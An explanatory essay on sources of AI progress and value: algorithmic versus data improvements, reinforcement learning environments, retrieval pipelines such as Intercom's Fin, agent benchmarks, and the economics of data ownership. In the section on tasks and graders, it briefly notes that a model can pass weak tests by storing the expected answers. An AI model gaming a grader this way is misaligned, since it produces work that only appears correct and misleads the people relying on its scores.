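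Suppose an old method gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in computation, a new one gains 12, and both score the same at 10¹⁸ operations. At 10²⁰ operations, the new method is 4 points ahead, and the old one would need 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as much computation to catch up. At 10²⁵, the gap is 14 points, and the old method would need 10^1.4, or about 25, times as much. A laboratory that adopts the new method and then only buys more processors will therefore seem to make algorithmic progress every year without inventing anything further.

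Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect by training models of different designs at several scales, including a modern transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent neural network. According to Epoch AI's guide, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.6. If the trends are extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the innovations studied together improve efficiency more than 20,000-fold.

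Most of that gain came from the transformer and from "Chinchilla rebalancing", which means training a smaller model on more text for the same total computation. The many other innovations of the period contributed little. The transformer is algorithmic novelty by any definition, but Chinchilla rebalancing is harder to classify because it required only a better decision about how much text to use, not a new architecture or better text.

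Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments up to 10¹⁸ operations, and under 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, so the figure for 10²³ extrapolates the trend at least a hundred-thousandfold. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), reached a different conclusion. It fitted several formulas to published results and found that changes in how steeply performance improves with scale had contributed very little. But its evidence came from models that companies had already built, and those models grew larger over time, so steeper improvement with scale can be hard to distinguish from a steady stream of small inventions. Controlled experiments separate the two better, if their trends continue at larger scales.

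Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that companies themselves are misled, because they probably compare each new method with one from a few months earlier at a similar scale. The distortion is much larger for outsiders who compare today's transformer with an LSTM from a decade ago.

The two experiments also use measures that favour opposite answers. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predicted text from the same source, which better training text can do little to improve. Patel and Han compared scores on question-answering tests, which modern filters are good at improving, and their models were too small to benefit fully from a steeper line. Gundlach and colleagues warn that inventions that steepen the line may look modest at small scales. The factor of 3.7 for model recipes may therefore be too low for large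 models, and the factor of 12.0 for data may be too high.

The guide concludes that data and scale-dependence both matter. It also notes that models improved during the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which is more consistent with better data than with inventions that need scale to be useful.

### Images and the size of the dataset

Research on images is sometimes taken as evidence against the data explanation. Erdil and Besiroglu analysed more than a hundred models that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. They assumed that accuracy depends on an effective amount of computation and an effective amount of data, and allowed each to grow over time as methods improved:

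effective computation = *a* + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computation)

effective data = *b* + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(number of images)

The bracketed terms that contain the year represent new methods. The 0.159 means that new methods let later models reach the same accuracy with less computation. The 0.019 is too small to distinguish from zero, so new methods hardly reduced the number of images needed. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

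They used Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement from AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, to ViT-e, a very large transformer. They attributed 42% of the improvement to algorithms, 44% to more computation and 15% to more images.

This does not contradict Millidge. The analysis measures data by the number of images, not by how well they were chosen or labelled, and attributes everything that improved with the year to algorithms, so better images would also count as algorithmic progress. But many of the models were trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, which left little room for curation, so it is reasonable to attribute most of the progress in that period to better models. Researchers working with text had more room for curation because they could choose from the whole web.

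### Tasks and graders as data

After pretraining, companies increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores its attempts receive. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The model writes eight repairs, and a grader (in this case, a set of software tests) gives 1 to each repair that works and 0 to the rest. If two work, the average score is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, so the two successes count as +0.75 and the six failures as −0.25. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

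If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Somebody therefore has to supply tasks of the right difficulty, and harder ones as the model improves. Somebody also has to build the software in which the model works, such as a copy of a shopping website, and write a grader that the model cannot fool. If the tests check only three inputs, for example, a program that simply stores those three answers will pass. Engineers call the task, software and grader together an environment. According to Epoch AI, environments are among the data on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars.

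Reinforcement learning has a different training objective from next-token prediction, so introducing it to language models counts as algorithmic novelty. Building the environments the model trains in is data engineering, though of a very different kind from Banko and Brill's, because nobody writes down the right answer for the model to copy. The algorithm and the environments are of little use without each other. Reinforcement learning also works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, which depends on its pretraining and so partly on the text used for it.

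Gains made after pretraining have been large, so an account of progress that covers only pretraining misses much of it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. After pretraining, the two were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers models that anyone can download. It estimates that with pretraining quality held constant, their capability rises about half as fast as it does at the frontier of such models, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

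Some evidence suggests that the gains are largest where companies have built suitable environments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure used a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress there may not have sped up because reinforcement learning had not concentrated on conditions like these, whereas a new algorithm that made models better at everything should have helped there too. This is only a hint, because it rests on one test and because, in the same months, laboratories also began letting models compute for longer before answering.

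Nobody has published a grid for this stage like the one for pretraining. Making one would require testing old and new training methods on both old and new sets of environments, and the best sets are secret.

### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. These figures might seem to offer a test at full scale. They are logarithms of perplexity, the score used for the billion-word benchmark, and lower is again better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

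OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

These figures don't show how much of the progress came from data and how much from algorithms. Each model has a single loss figure, which falls whether OpenAI uses more computation, a better architecture or better text. Testing every model on the same code from OpenAI makes the figures easier to compare, but it also makes them sensitive to how much high-quality code is in the training text. Adding more would probably reduce the loss on OpenAI's code faster than the loss on novels or medical notes.

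Computation alone may explain much of the break. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company applied a backlog of ordinary improvements in early 2026, then carried out several larger training runs in quick succession. The backlog could consist of better data, better algorithms or both.

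The slow period before the break is also open to question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and reports a concern that they may not be adjusted for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. If the new method split the same file into 10% fewer tokens, a new model that predicted the whole file exactly as well as the old one would have a loss per token of 0.91/0.9, or 1.01, instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change of this kind would hide real progress and make the later fall look more sudden, but it could not produce that fall if OpenAI kept the new method.

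Two broader indexes of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers. Reinforcement learning may affect that benefit, but it does not enter the loss at all. Kaplan (2026) stressed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in December.

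To measure how much of the fall came from data and how much from algorithms, OpenAI would have to disclose the computation used for each model, then apply an older training recipe to the newer text and a newer recipe to the older text. Doing this with small models would take little computation, but the results would raise the same doubts about scale as Patel and Han's.

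## What data work remains when a product is built on someone else's model?

Most companies that use language models send requests to a general model that another company trained and that their competitors can also rent. They still control what goes into each request, including the instructions, the documents the software looks up, and the company records it can read. They also choose the tests a new version has to pass, and some collect examples for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrow task. Most of this work is data engineering because it determines what data a model receives or learns from.

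### From a customer's question to a reply

Suppose the kitchenware shop uses Fin, a customer support assistant from the software company Intercom. A customer asks to return a pan, bought in March and used ever since, because it won't heat on a new induction hob.

*How We Built a World-Class Reranker for Fin* (Yarullin, 2025) describes how Fin produces a reply. Before any customer writes in, software splits the shop's help articles into passages and computes an embedding for each, which is a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a customer's message arrives, a small language model condenses it into a short query, such as "Can I return a used pan?" Fin finds the 40 passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A second model, the reranker, compares each passage with the query more carefully and puts the best ones first. Fin passes as many of these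 as fit within a length limit to the answering model, which writes the reply. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

Bad data can spoil the reply at any of these steps:

| Step | Fault | Wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Storing articles | Last year's returns policy is still there beside the new one | Offers a refund that the shop no longer gives |
| Splitting articles | "Returns within 90 days" and "except used cookware" end up in different passages | Promises a refund on a used pan |
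| Condensing the message | The query leaves out the word "used" | Quotes the rule for unused pans |
| Finding passages | The passage about used pans comes 41st | Says that the shop has no such rule |
| Reading the order | The delivery date is missing | Counts the 90 days from the wrong day |

A better answering model might detect that two policies contradict each other and request clarification about which one applies, but it could not restore an exception that was missing from its input.

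### Tests and examples from real conversations

Intercom used to rent its reranker from another company, Cohere. Yarullin's team replaced it with one trained on 400,000 real customer queries, each with 40 candidate passages that a large language model had put in order. For every pair in which passage *i* should rank above passage *j*, training adds a penalty of

ln(1 + e^(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ))

where *s* is the reranker's score. If the better passage scores 2 and the worse one 1, the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31. The team used an established method and an openly available starting model, so it was mainly the data that was new.

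On a test set of 3,000 real queries, the new reranker improved normalised discounted cumulative gain from 0.570 to 0.665, or 17%. When the team ran 1,500 recent conversations through the whole pipeline, the share of useful passages that fitted within the length limit rose from 67.7% to 69.8%, a much smaller gain of 3%. The first test may have overstated the improvement, because language models had supplied both the reranker's training labels and most of the test's correct answers. In an A/B test on 1.5 million conversations, Fin resolved significantly more of them with the new reranker, but Intercom does not disclose the size of that gain.

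Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, told the podcast Chain of Thought in early 2026 that Fin's resolution rate had risen from about 30% to nearly 70%. He attributed the "vast majority" of the improvement to the systems around the main language model, such as retrieval and reranking, though this is an insider's estimate rather than an experimental result.

Whenever a customer reports that Fin made something up, Intercom adds the case to its tests. Reid still trusts only A/B tests, partly because slower replies, oddly, almost always lead to more resolutions, including those that customers explicitly confirm. A new version that writes longer answers can therefore appear better just because it takes longer, and no stored test set would reveal this.

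Intercom has also changed its mind about fine-tuning. In Fin's early days, A/B tests showed no benefit from fine-tuning over writing better instructions, and a much better general model came out every few months. Reid now thinks general models are about as capable as the core task requires, which makes cost and precise control more important. The company had been spending perhaps $250,000 a month to condense customers' messages, and saved almost all of that by fine-tuning a small open model.

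Soon afterwards, Intercom also replaced the answering model with Apex, a model trained on the company's own support data. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, this raised one large customer's resolution rate from 68% to 75%, the biggest jump from any single change to Fin. So the surrounding systems may have contributed most in total, but the largest single step came from replacing the answering model, which was itself partly data work. Intercom told VentureBeat that Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 tied at 71.1%. Its successor, Apex 2.0, produced 8.6% more confirmed resolutions, according to Intercom's *Fin's CX Model Suite*, but it combined a stronger base model with new training data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

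### Better retrieval or a better model?

Some researchers have varied both sides in one task. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, gave language models 830 difficult questions and a search tool covering about 100,000 documents. One version of the tool used BM25, a decades-old method that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The other compared embeddings from a neural network. These were the shares of correct answers:

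| | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| **GPT-5** | 55.9% | 70.1% |

Upgrading the model added 41 points with keyword search and 35 with embedding search. Upgrading the search added 21 points with the older model and 14 with the newer one. Averaged over the two possible orders of upgrading, the model accounts for 38 of the 55.5 points gained and the search for 17.5.

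GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.1 came largely from finding more documents. With keyword search, GPT-5 searched 23 times per question and found 62% of the relevant documents, while GPT-4.1 searched 10 times and found 16%. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the relevant documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, far more than GPT-5 did with either search tool. GPT-4.1 could understand the evidence but was bad at searching for it. A company whose software reliably finds the relevant documents may therefore gain little from a more expensive model.

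The embedding search in this experiment was itself a neural network with 8 billion parameters, so the comparison is partly between two model upgrades. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) kept the old keyword method and improved how the model used it. They adjusted its settings for long documents, stored up to 1,000 results per search instead of five, and let the model browse the list and choose which results to open. GPT-5's score rose 16 points, from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above its score with embedding search, and the cost of the full test fell from $400 to $95. Switching to GPT-5.5 then raised the score another 9 points, to 83.1%, so the engineering added more than the newer model did. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though also newer than GPT-5, both scored below it under the same five-minute limit.

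The better search method also depends on the documents. *SAGE* (2026) found that keyword search consistently beat embedding search on a collection of documents about twice as long as those in BrowseComp-Plus. One explanation is that BrowseComp-Plus documents tend to give the answer early, which suits an embedding network that processes only the beginning of each document.

Cleaner documents can matter as much as better search. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), AI agents answered questions using a large collection of PDF files. Changing only the parser, the software that turns pages and tables into text, changed accuracy by up to 22 points. Good parsing also cut the average time per question from 23.6 minutes to 3.9.

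None of these experiments compares the two kinds of upgrade at equal cost. Renting a newer model can be as simple as changing a line of code and rerunning the tests, but Intercom would have to recompute the embeddings of more than 300 million documents every time it changed its retrieval model.

### Work that newer models made unnecessary

Some data work loses its value when a better model becomes available. *Upgrade the Retriever First* (Mangla, 2026) tested the common practice of having a language model write a title, summary, keywords and sample questions for every passage before indexing it. On 951 questions about research papers, adding this text raised the share of evidence found by 5.5 points compared with adding only the section headings. With a stronger embedding model, the advantage shrank to 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The stronger model with only the headings,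 which are free, also beat the weaker model with all the generated text, so a team that had paid to generate that text would have done better to change the embedding model.

Instructions go out of date too. In February 2026, SWE-rebench (2026), a test of programming ability, removed the worked examples from its prompts because modern models no longer needed them. Retrieval also became less necessary for single documents once models could read more text at a time. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) recounts that an early model did as well with a few retrieved passages as with the whole document, whereas GPT-4 did better on several tests when given the whole document, at a higher cost.

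Whether retrieval remains useful depends on what the model already knows. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026), retrieval raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 from 76.1% to 82.6% and significantly improved three other models, but made no significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 mini. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used questions about a fictional world, Aventuria, that the models knew almost nothing about. Without retrieval, a larger model did no better than a smaller one, and both scored close to the minimum. The shop's returns policy is closer to the Aventuria case, because no general model will have learned a rule that the shop changed last week.

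A capable model also can't replace a search index just by looking through the files. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), an agent that looked through the files roughly matched plain keyword search on a small collection. On the full collection, it scored about 37, compared with 55 for keyword search alone and 69 for an agent that used keyword search.

### Questions about a company's own records

Products that answer questions such as "What did we earn from steel pans in May?" need to query a database. The model writes the query in SQL, the standard database language, but it needs information on which table holds sales and whether "earn" includes refunds. Companies often record this information in a semantic layer, which describes the database in business terms.

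Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, tested how much a model gains from knowing where the data is. They used tasks from Spider 2.0, a benchmark of questions about realistic company databases. Every agent could read the business terms, but only some had a tool that looked up the actual table and column behind each term. The others had to guess. On 197 tasks, the success rates were:

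| | Without lookup | With lookup |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-27B** (smaller, open) | 9.6% | 57.9% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 58.2% | 83.1% |

Giving the weaker model the lookup tool added about 48 points, almost exactly as much as replacing it with the stronger model. Each upgrade added only about 25 points on top of the other, so the two partly substituted for each other. The experiment probably exaggerates the value of the lookup tool, because its rules did not let agents list the database's tables, which a real agent could usually do.

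In another test, Khoeurn and colleagues replaced every table and column name with a meaningless code but left the old names in 9% of the written descriptions. Gemini scored 3 points lower than it did with fully updated descriptions, and Qwen scored 23 points lower, even though both had the lookup tool. A stronger model can evidently make up for some outdated documentation.

More engineering did not always help. The original system had a more elaborate tool that translated business terms into finished SQL. Replacing it with the plain lookup raised Gemini's success rate from 64.8% to 83.1%, mainly because the agent had been using its turns on the old tool and then writing the query itself.

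The best published systems combine both kinds of work. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports 94.15% on one track of Spider 2.0, using Gemini 3 Pro and a curated semantic layer. A standard agent without the layer scored 23% to 26%, but it also used older models, so the layer does not account for the whole difference. On another track, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 50.6%, according to *Spider-2.0-Lite*, a table from Interfaze, which sells a competing model.

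Among models of similar strength, business definitions can matter more than the choice of model. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau, 2026) compared three frontier models with and without a document of such definitions, and the document accounted for essentially all the significant variation in the results. Because the models differed so little, the experiment could not show what a large model upgrade would do. Good table names can serve the same purpose as a separate document. *The 7-Table Fallacy* (axiussdc) reports that in a test at the database company MotherDuck, frontier models answered 94% to 95% of questions on an easier benchmark from the raw table definitions alone.

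### Agents that build pipelines

AI agents can now do a good deal of the data engineering themselves. *ELT-Bench* (2025) asks an agent to build 100 complete pipelines. In each, the agent has to copy data from sources such as databases and files into a central warehouse, then write SQL that turns it into specified tables. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, repeated the test with the same agent software and a newer model:

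| | Copying the data | Building the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, corrected test | 96% | 32.5% |

The correction involved repairing data. Zanoli and colleagues had another model investigate 660 columns that the agent had apparently got wrong, and a data engineer checked its reports. A third of the mismatches came from errors in the benchmark. Some answers were right but in a different format, and for 30 columns no reasonable query could reproduce the supposedly correct values. A company using a test set like this would count some correct answers as failures.

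Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now, but they still show that building tables is harder than copying data. Copying has a clear definition of success, while building a table often requires knowing what somebody meant. If the shop asks for a table of "active customers", the agent has to guess whether someone who bought a pan last year counts. Zanoli and colleagues left such ambiguities in the test because agents will encounter them at work.

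The run with Sonnet 4.5 cost $343 and took about 55 hours, or $3.43 and 33 minutes per pipeline. But only 66 of the 203 tables passed even the corrected test, so somebody would have to identify the 137 that failed.

### Necessary but no longer scarce

Products will depend on data engineering as much as before, even if agents make it cheap. Software company dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, tested models on 11 questions about an insurance database. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports that the best result was 98.2% with a hand-built layer and 64.5% without one. Muller-Molina's own company then had software examine the database and work out the missing information, and answered all 11 questions correctly in each of 20 runs. Eleven questions about one database are a narrow test, and both companies were promoting their products.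 But if the result holds more widely, the information still adds over 30 points of accuracy, even though the labour of writing it down has little value.

When agents make data engineering less expensive, companies do more of it. Suppose linking the shop's hob records to its search page would bring in $3,000 a year but cost $10,000 in engineers' time. The shop leaves the project alone. If an agent can do it for $100, the shop goes ahead with it and with other projects that were too expensive before. But each additional project is worth less than the last, and rival shops can have the same work done at the same price. An ablation test would not detect the drop in cost, since removing the data layer does the same harm whether building it took a month of work or five minutes of computing.

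Agents cannot produce facts that nobody has recorded or decide for the shop what counts as an active customer. They also cannot easily recreate years of evidence about which replies solved a customer's problem. Intercom argues that even an elite team could not have built Apex without the tests Intercom derived from billions of data points about customer service. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but the reranker supports part of it, because the starting model was free to anyone while the 400,000 queries came from Intercom's own customers.

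## Who earns the money, the owners of data or the inventors of algorithms?

The free model behind Intercom's reranker may have improved Fin's replies more than the company's own customer queries did, but it gave Intercom no advantage over rivals, who could use it too. An input can therefore create a lot of value without earning its owner or inventor much money.

### Two shops and one algorithm

Suppose two kitchenware shops, North and South, sell the same pans. An order costs either shop $50 in stock and delivery, and competition has pushed both prices down to $50. North's engineers then invent a better ranking algorithm and publish it, and South adopts it. The algorithm helps customers find suitable pans, which is worth $5 to them per order. If North raises its price to $55, South can charge $54 and take its customers, and the undercutting continues until both charge $50 again. On 100,000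 orders a year, the algorithm creates $500,000 of value, and customers get all of it.

North also has private records of which pans customers returned and why. These make its recommendations worth another $2 per order. South has no such records, so North can now charge just under $52 and still attract every customer, earning nearly $200,000 a year. The records create less than half as much value as the algorithm but account for all the profit.

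The result would be different if North had kept the algorithm secret:

| | Value per order | Extra profit if both shops have it | Extra profit if only North has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm** | $5 | None | Up to $500,000 a year |
| **Return records** | $2 | None | Up to $200,000 a year |

In this example, the profit from data or an algorithm depends on who else has it and what it costs. North would lose money on the records if collecting them cost $250,000 a year. Real customers don't compare shops this carefully, so companies usually keep some of the value of an improvement even when competitors have it too. Google has profited from the transformer, which its researchers published in 2017, but so have OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

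### When a hundred times more data hardly helps

Private data is worth little if a rival's smaller collection does the job nearly as well. Suppose a shop estimates how often customers click on a pan by counting clicks over *n* displays. If the true rate is 10%, the typical error of the estimate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / *n*) = 0.3 / √*n*

The shop needs four times as much data to halve the error. The table compares a small shop with one that has a hundred times as many customers:

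| Typical error, in percentage points | Small shop | Large shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Popular pan** (10,000 or 1,000,000 displays) | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| **Rare pan** (10 or 1,000 displays) | 9.5 | 0.95 |

The large shop's estimate is ten times more precise for both pans. The extra precision hardly matters for the popular pan, because an error of 0.3 points will rarely put it in the wrong place on the page. For the rare pan, only the large shop can tell a click rate of 5% from one of 12%.

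Amazon's sales forecasts show that the kind of data a company adds also matters. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) compared how forecasts changed with more products and with a longer sales history for each one. In theory, both should reduce errors at a diminishing rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of products or periods. In practice, longer histories improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns, but more products in the same line mostly made no difference.

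A wider product range doesn't by itself improve a retailer's forecasts, and a newcomer can build up a sales history by waiting. Researchers found that Amazon's forecasts improved over the years even after accounting for product range and length of sales history, and they attributed the improvement to new models and better technology.

### Popular and rare searches

Search engines learn from clicks which results people want for a given query. Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide, so it has far more click data than anyone else. If that data is the reason its results are better, forcing Google to share it might help its competitors.

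Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues tested this with Cliqz, a small German search engine, in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025). In April 2020 Cliqz ran 5,000 queries through the same algorithm with 12 different amounts of click data, from 0.1% of its records to all of them. Assessors then rated the results for 493 of the queries, along with results from Google and Bing, on a seven-point scale. They did not know which search engine had produced the results.

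For popular queries, Cliqz's results improved until Cliqz was using about 20% of its data, then levelled off at roughly the same quality as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, although Cliqz's users entered each one only about once a week.

This looks much like the two pans, but the way Cliqz reduced its data may have exaggerated the contrast. It multiplied each page's click count by the fraction of data it was keeping and rounded down. At 1%, pages with 1,000 and 300 clicks still have 10 and 3, so they stay in the same order. At 50%, a page with a single click drops to zero, whereas deleting clicks at random would have preserved half of all such clicks. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative for other reasons, including that they did not retrain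 the algorithm on the reduced data.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated what Google's data would do for Bing, a much larger rival. They followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing's records for a year and measured how often people clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. Interest in a query can fade for reasons unrelated to the search engine, for example when a news story gets old. They therefore counted only changes in the click rate that came from Bing putting a different result at the top. Their estimate for a query with *n* past searches was

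click rate = constant + 0.0056 × (*n*^0.054 − 1) / 0.054

This curve is close to a logarithm. The click rate rises by 1.4 percentage points between one past search and ten, and by 2.0 points between 1,000 and 10,000. The second increase takes 9,000 more searches instead of nine, so each extra search adds nearly 700 times less. With access to Google's data, Bing's overall click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

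Other data roughly supports the size of these effects. For a query that grows from one search to 5,000, the formula gives a gain of 6.1 points, compared with 3 to 5 points in Schäfer and Sapi's study of Yahoo, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023). They also found that a search engine learns faster from many users when it knows more about each of them. A curve that counts only searches may therefore understate the advantage of a company like Google, which has many users and long histories for them.

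### Why better results might not win customers

A better click rate earns Bing money only if it attracts users or advertisers. Allcott and colleagues ran a separate experiment on how people choose a search engine, with 2,354 desktop users in the United States. They paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks and secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for a random subset of them. These users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as nine points.

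The researchers put the two findings into a model of the market. In the model, giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's share unchanged at 88.9%, while removing users' inertia and their mistaken beliefs about Bing raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%. A third of the Google users who accepted $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks chose to stay with it afterward. Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, and these results suggest that the payments protect its profits partly by keeping people from trying other search engines.

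The estimate for data is the weakest part of this work, and the researchers call it speculative. They measured the curve on new queries, few of which ever become popular, and then extended it to all queries. They also left out mobile phones, where people may behave differently.

The Cliqz and Bing studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bing already has enough searches to answer many queries that Cliqz had hardly seen, so more data should help Bing less. The studies also measured different things. In the Cliqz study, Klein and colleagues asked whether data improves results, and they call data sharing necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient. Cliqz announced its closure shortly after the experiment.

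### Who gets paid in investment management

Economists can sometimes estimate how an industry's income divides between data and the people who work with it. Abis and Veldkamp (2022), in *The Changing Economics of Knowledge Production*, did this for investment management, where the main product is knowledge about what to buy and sell. Companies don't publish how much data they own, so the researchers inferred it from the companies' hiring.

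They sorted job advertisements from 2010 to 2018 into three groups: data managers, who collect and clean data; analysts who use machine learning; and analysts who use older methods. *How to Value Data in a World with AI*, Veldkamp's slides on the same work, gives the sample as 308,600 advertisements from 812 companies. From the advertisements and official figures on hiring and departures, they estimated how many people in each group every company employed. They took salaries from the pay-survey company PayScale. The average company had about 54 data managers, 32 analysts who used older methods and two who used machine learning.

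They assumed that a company's stock of usable data, *D*, loses 3% of its value each month and that data managers add to it:

next month's *D* = 0.97 × *D* + *M*^(1 − *φ*)

Here *M* is the number of data managers, and *φ* determines how quickly the benefit of hiring another one falls. Analysts then turn the data into knowledge:

knowledge = *A* × *D*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*)

Abis and Veldkamp's estimates put data's share of the income from knowledge at 81.6% for the older methods and 86.7% for machine learning. Analysts receive the rest, so their share falls from about 18% to 13% when a company switches to machine learning. This division assumes that companies hire until another analyst would cost as much as he or she adds.

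The company has to pay its data managers out of the 87% that goes to data, so not all of it is profit. In this model, a company that keeps its stock of data constant when interest rates are close to zero spends a fraction 1 − *φ* of data's income on those wages. With the main estimate of *φ*, 0.453, that is about 55%. Out of every $100 of knowledge made with machine learning, analysts would receive $13, data managers about $48 and the owner of the data about $39.

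These shares depend heavily on how fast data loses its value, which nobody knows precisely. If data loses 10% of its value a month instead of 3%, the estimate of *φ* drops to 0.01 and the data managers receive nearly all of data's income. If it loses 1% a month, the shift from analysts to data grows from 5 points to 23. The figures also come from one industry, at a time before companies had language models that could do some of the analysts' and data managers' work.

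The formula has no separate payment for the inventors of machine learning methods. A better algorithm appears as a higher *A* or a different *α*, and a company that uses a published algorithm pays its inventor nothing. The study therefore cannot directly compare what data owners and inventors earn. It does suggest that a new kind of algorithm can make data owners richer by getting more out of the data they already have. Veldkamp estimates that the total value of these companies' data rose from $320 billion to $400 billion between 2015 and 2018.

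### What AI laboratories pay for

At companies that build language models, most of the money goes to neither data owners nor inventors. Epoch AI compiled the 2025 expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
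| Computation for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including all other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |

Computation took about 70% of Anthropic's spending, 57% of MiniMax's and 62% of Z.ai's. The Anthropic figure comes from press reports and is less certain than the other two, which come from published accounts. None of the three breakdowns lists data separately, and salaries cover both people who prepare data and people who invent methods.

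Computation has become a much larger expense since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

The best information on data prices concerns reinforcement learning environments. Barber and Denain collected prices in early 2026 from 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers:

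| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a quarter |

One supplier estimated that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computation for each task during training. If so, the computation for a $500 task would cost nearly five times as much as the task itself, and a laboratory that saved $300 by buying a badly made one could waste far more than that. This gives sellers of good tasks some bargaining power. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. At the company's rate of spending a year later, that sum would have paid for about nine days of computation.

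Two founders of environment companies said exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A supplier that could have sold the same tasks to four or five laboratories gains nothing from exclusivity at that price, but the buyer must think it worthwhile to keep the tasks from its rivals. North's profit depended on its return records in the same way.

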